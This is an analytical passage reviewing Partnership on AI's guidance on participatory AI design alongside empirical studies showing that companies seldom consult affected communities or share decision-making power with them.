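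The guidance tells teams to decide in advance what they will do if participants identify clear and direct harms, and one option is to withdraw from the project. It doesn't specify how serious the harm must be. Partnership on AI also acknowledges that a company can no longer claim "plausible deniability" once participants have pointed out a serious problem. Some managers may prefer not to ask for that reason. A team should therefore put in writing, before the first session, who can stop the project and on what grounds.

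In some respects the guidance is more cautious than the 2022 paper. It says that fully empowering marginalized participants "may not be an option" for a company, and that some participants may not want to attend weekly or monthly meetings for a long time. Park had already conceded that commercial teams were unlikely to empower participants fully, so this is mostly a change of emphasis. But the guidance's questions about vetoes and data ownership are more specific about power than anything in the 2022 paper.

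The guidance fits less well with Park's warning about participant washing when it tries to persuade companies to take part. Among the reasons to engage the public, Partnership on AI mentions that disclosing the details can be good publicity and "an easy win". The prospect of good publicity may well get a budget approved, but it also gives the company a motive to exaggerate.

The task force that contributed to Park's text had 18 members, including academics, advocates, researchers from IBM, Google, Apple, Intel and eBay, and Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku Media, which is behind the Māori speech project. Partnership on AI says it paid for the whole initiative, including honoraria for qualifying members. The MacArthur Foundation provided a venue and meals for one working session, and Google paid for travel to the 2024 workshop.

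The task force admits that all its members work in AI or digital technology. Unlike many people companies consult, they earn more than a living wage and have time to spend on these questions. Most identify as members of marginalized groups and work closely with their communities, which helps, but an expert's experiences may still be very different from those of most people in their community. PAI also took comments online and held feedback sessions with Google Research, but these are better ways to reach people who build AI than people who have never heard of PAI.

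## How the paper was received and whether companies do what it asks

Few people seem to have written about *Making AI Inclusive* itself. A brief search found no review of it and only one work that cites it by name, *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) by Kallina, Bohné and Singh. They list it among 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, but neither adopt nor criticise what Park says. Other citations may well exist. The paper could also have had influence without attracting academic comment, since Park wrote it partly for practitioners, who seldom publish accounts of what they read at work.

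The study by Kallina and colleagues is more useful on a broader question, which is whether commercial developers do what guidance like Park's asks.

### What guidance asks for and what developers do

Kallina and colleagues first examined why the 56 documents recommend involving stakeholders, a term that covers a company's own lawyers as well as outsiders. The documents come from 29 organisations, including the World Health Organization and Amnesty International. None come from companies, whose practice the researchers wanted to compare with the guidance. Guidance from 26 of the organisations presents involvement as a way to rebalance decision-making power. Park's second principle, that engagement must address power asymmetries, is therefore close to the standard view among people who write guidance.

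The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners online and interviewed ten of them. Respondents answered most questions about one specific system they had worked on, which made them less likely to describe best practice instead of what had happened.

Practitioners' motives for involving stakeholders were mostly commercial. When asked for their reasons, 58% chose understanding people's needs, 48% chose better usability and 41% chose a closer fit with customers' expectations. Only 11% chose giving agency to the people the system affects, and they tended to rank it low. Kallina and colleagues count understanding needs as a commercial motive. That is a little harsh, because a practitioner could also choose it out of concern for people, though the 11% figure doesn't depend on that classification.

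The survey also asked whom each system was likely to affect and whom the team had involved. The published percentages work out at these numbers of respondents:

| Group | Expected the system to affect this group | Of those, involved the group | All who involved the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-users | 97 (75%) | 60 | 75 (58%) |
| Impacted non-users | 42 (32%) | 6 | 14 (11%) |
| General public | 37 (28%) | 3 | 5 (4%) |

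Companies have an obvious reason to consult end-users, but only 11 of the 130 respondents had involved end-users at particular risk.

Kallina and colleagues tested whether teams that expected to affect a group were more likely to involve it. They found no significant difference and concluded that expectation and involvement were independent, which the data can't establish. Three of the 37 respondents who expected to affect the public had involved it, compared with two of the other 93, and a test on numbers this small could easily miss a real difference. It is safer to conclude that few respondents had involved the public, whether or not they expected to affect it.

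Companies did no better at following Park's third principle, that outsiders can take part at every stage. The most common ways of involving outsiders were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%). Both need something to test, so they usually come after a team has decided what the system is for.

Eight of the ten interviewees said most outside involvement came late, and none had worked out a system's objectives with its users or with affected non-users. Nearly all said their own management or a client's had imposed the objective, but three had used outside input to check whether it was worth pursuing.

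The sample was far from ideal. Of the 130 respondents, 99 came through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers filtered for related skills and relied on people's own accounts of their AI experience. 82% of respondents were men, 84% lived in Europe, and more than three-quarters had worked on AI for three years or less. A junior engineer may not know that another team held a community workshop, so the figures could be somewhat low. But the recruitment notice mentioned stakeholder involvement and probably attracted people who cared about it, which could have raised the figures. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but a gap as wide as 37 to three would remain even if the figures were off by a good deal.

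A more basic limit is that the study doesn't report whether respondents had read any guidance. It compares guidance with practice, but it can't show whether guidance changes practice, let alone whether Park's paper does.

Earlier research gives some reason to doubt that companies will do what the paper asks. Kallina and colleagues cite several studies in which practitioners found guidance on responsible AI too abstract to act on, and one which found that knowing about ethical principles did not by itself change what practitioners did. None of this research was about Park's paper. The complaint about abstraction fits her four principles fairly well but is less fair to her six planning tasks, which at least specify what a team should find out.

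There is also some evidence that guidance helps. Kallina and colleagues cite research by Yildirim and colleagues on how employees use it to win support from senior managers. A user-experience researcher who already agrees with Park could still use the paper to show her director that PAI recommends paying participants.

### Participants seldom get to decide

Projects that set out to be participatory have done only a little better. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) examined 80 research papers whose authors said they had used participatory methods to design AI, and interviewed 12 of those authors. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface. Only eight let them help shape the system's scope and purpose, and only eight let them contribute to technical choices such as which features a model uses.

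Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. Of the 68 that collected people's preferences or values, 57 did so only once. None invited participants to an early discussion of how the process should work or what their role should be, although Park wants teams to ask whether participants can change when and how they contribute. One interviewee admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but argued this was better than nothing.

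Delgado and colleagues also found that no project let participants rule out AI. That result partly reflects how the researchers chose the papers, because a team that participants had persuaded to drop AI would have had no AI system to write about.

Some teams used substitutes for the people they wanted to hear from. One project on a health counselling chatbot used actors trained to play patients. Other teams asked colleagues who shared a background with the intended users, or trained a model on participants' choices and used it to vote on their behalf. Such models can go out of date quickly. In one project on allocating resources, many participants' priorities changed during the exercise.

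These findings are relevant to Park's suggestion that liaison staff should act in community members' interests when those members have no part in decisions. Delgado and colleagues warn that such intermediaries may amplify some people's views and leave others out. In one project, a researcher who worked on the algorithm hardly spoke to the participants because colleagues trained in human-computer interaction handled those conversations. A good liaison can make engagement easier, but can also leave the people who build the model with no direct contact with those it affects.

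The evidence from companies is no more encouraging than the evidence from academic projects. For *Going public*, Lara Groves and colleagues at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed nine people from commercial AI labs and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023, just after Park's paper came out. Most interviewees approved of public participation and could name methods for it, but few could describe using one. They most often mentioned consulting outsiders, generally subject experts rather than members of the public. Groves and colleagues concluded that the participation that did take place gave participants no decision-making power.

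Some managers seem to have wanted a particular answer. One of Groves's interviewees recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants, and an interviewee in Kallina's study described similar pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Two anecdotes don't show how common this is, but it could happen even when an engagement has enough time and money.

Groves and colleagues sent 47 personal invitations, and many of those who accepted were already interested in the subject. Labs may also do more than outsiders can see. Interviewees said companies had little incentive to publish their methods, which might count as intellectual property or attract bad publicity. Still, people who worked in the labs and cared about the subject would probably have known of more examples if much participation were happening in private.

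Malik, Bano and Zowghi (2025), in *Diversity and Inclusion in AI*, report a more recent survey of people who work on AI and machine learning. Most considered diversity and inclusion essential for reducing bias, but their organisations practised them inconsistently. This suggests that approval is still more common than practice, but the survey covers hiring and datasets as well as engagement, so it doesn't confirm any of Kallina's figures.

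### Can participation scale to general-purpose models?

Park's planning method starts by identifying the people a system may affect. This is feasible for an algorithm that grades A-levels but much harder for a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, which might help one person write a cover letter and another decide whom to hire.

Groves's interviewees had already run into this problem. They found it easier to get useful comments on a product with a clear purpose. One recalled inviting members of the public to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general terms, but the discussion lacked focus and the company didn't think it had a useful effect.

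Consent is also difficult at this scale. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 people with indirect relationships to AI systems, including data workers, activists and developers. They argue that to participate meaningfully, people must first be informed, then consent, then have some control over the outcome. Companies often seek consent from people who supply data only through terms of service, and Ajmani and colleagues don't think such broad agreements can provide it. Someone who posted a photograph online in 2007 could hardly have known that it would help train an image generator more than a decade later. Most such people were never informed, so they could not give the active consent that Park's first principle requires.

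Several projects, reviewed in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025), have tried to solve the problem of scale by asking more people how language models should behave. One gathered suggestions from about 1,000 Americans for the "constitution" of Anthropic's models, the written principles that guide their training. Another recorded the preferences of 1,500 English speakers. Peter and Devlin classify all the projects they review as consultative, because participants gave opinions but had no power over the final model. They say that, in its later models, Anthropic adopted only one of the principles the public had voted for, although it acknowledged that the public's list overlapped little with its own.

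One principle is better than none, and a developer can have good reasons to reject popular suggestions, since some might be unsafe or too vague to train a model on. But Anthropic alone decided which suggestions to keep, and surveying more people wouldn't have given participants any more power over that decision.

A more promising approach is to involve people closer to the point where they use a system. In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist and colleagues argue that training the largest models, which can cost more than a billion dollars, has barriers to participation that no community process can realistically overcome. They focus instead on systems that developers build on top of these models for a particular group or task, and describe projects in schools, agriculture and manufacturing. This seems sensible, because a group of teachers can say far more about a tutoring program for their own pupils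 than about AI in general.

The drawback is that the teachers can't change earlier decisions, such as whose writing the underlying model was trained on. Elmqvist and colleagues raise such questions but don't claim to resolve them. They also cite Young and colleagues, who argue that participation would need investment in infrastructure comparable to what has allowed commercial AI to grow. It is hard to see who would fund that, since a company that did would be paying for a check on its own decisions.

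### Incentives or authority?

One explanation for the gap between guidance and practice is that Park's principles are right but companies have too little reason to follow them. Nearly half of Kallina's interviewees wished their managers gave broader involvement a higher priority, and eight of the ten said that what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with commercial interests. One interviewee had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group but found that management cared about bad press that might "affect our numbers". Even bad press may be too weak an incentive, since one of Groves's interviewees said that five years of critical headlines about the technology industry had not affected share prices or revenue.

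The law seems to be a stronger incentive. Among Kallina's respondents, 28% involved stakeholders to meet legal requirements, and this group ranked it second among their motives. Respondents in regulated industries were much more likely to have brought in an external risk assessor (17%, against 2% in other industries). They also involved impacted non-users more often (17% against 5%), but that difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

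Another explanation is that voluntary principles addressed to practitioners can't change who makes the decisions. When Kallina and colleagues asked who determined which stakeholders to involve, 44% of respondents named the development team, 35% named senior executives, and 35% named the legal team. Only 9% named user-experience researchers, who most often do the consulting. Even researchers who accept all four of Park's principles may have no decision-making authority to share with the people they consult.

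The history of participatory design gives some support to this view. According to Elmqvist and colleagues, the practice grew out of projects between researchers and Scandinavian trade unions in the 1970s, when workers feared that computers would replace or deskill them. Those workers had strong unions and legal protections, so their influence didn't depend on persuading managers to accept a set of principles. Most people AI companies consult have no comparable organisation.

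Both explanations are probably true, but of different principles. Better incentives might be enough to get companies to consult people earlier, because early advice can save money and a company gives up nothing by listening to it. Sharing power is different because the company has to accept that it may be overruled. A company with a strong incentive to consult could consult thousands of people and still make every decision itself. In Kallina's survey, regulation was associated with more involvement of lawyers and assessors but not of the general public, whose involvement stood at 3% in regulated industries and 5% elsewhere. Those regulations probably had other aims, so this isn't a fair test of what the law could achieve.

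Kallina and colleagues propose a law with this aim. Before developing a system, a company would have to complete an impact assessment and report how it had agreed the system's objective with the communities affected. Unlike a white paper for practitioners, the law would reach the executives who set objectives. It could also lead to the "cat and mouse game" that one of Groves's interviewees expected between companies and regulators. A company could choose its objective first, hold two friendly workshops and describe the result as an agreement. That would be harder if the communities could dispute the company's account before the project went ahead.
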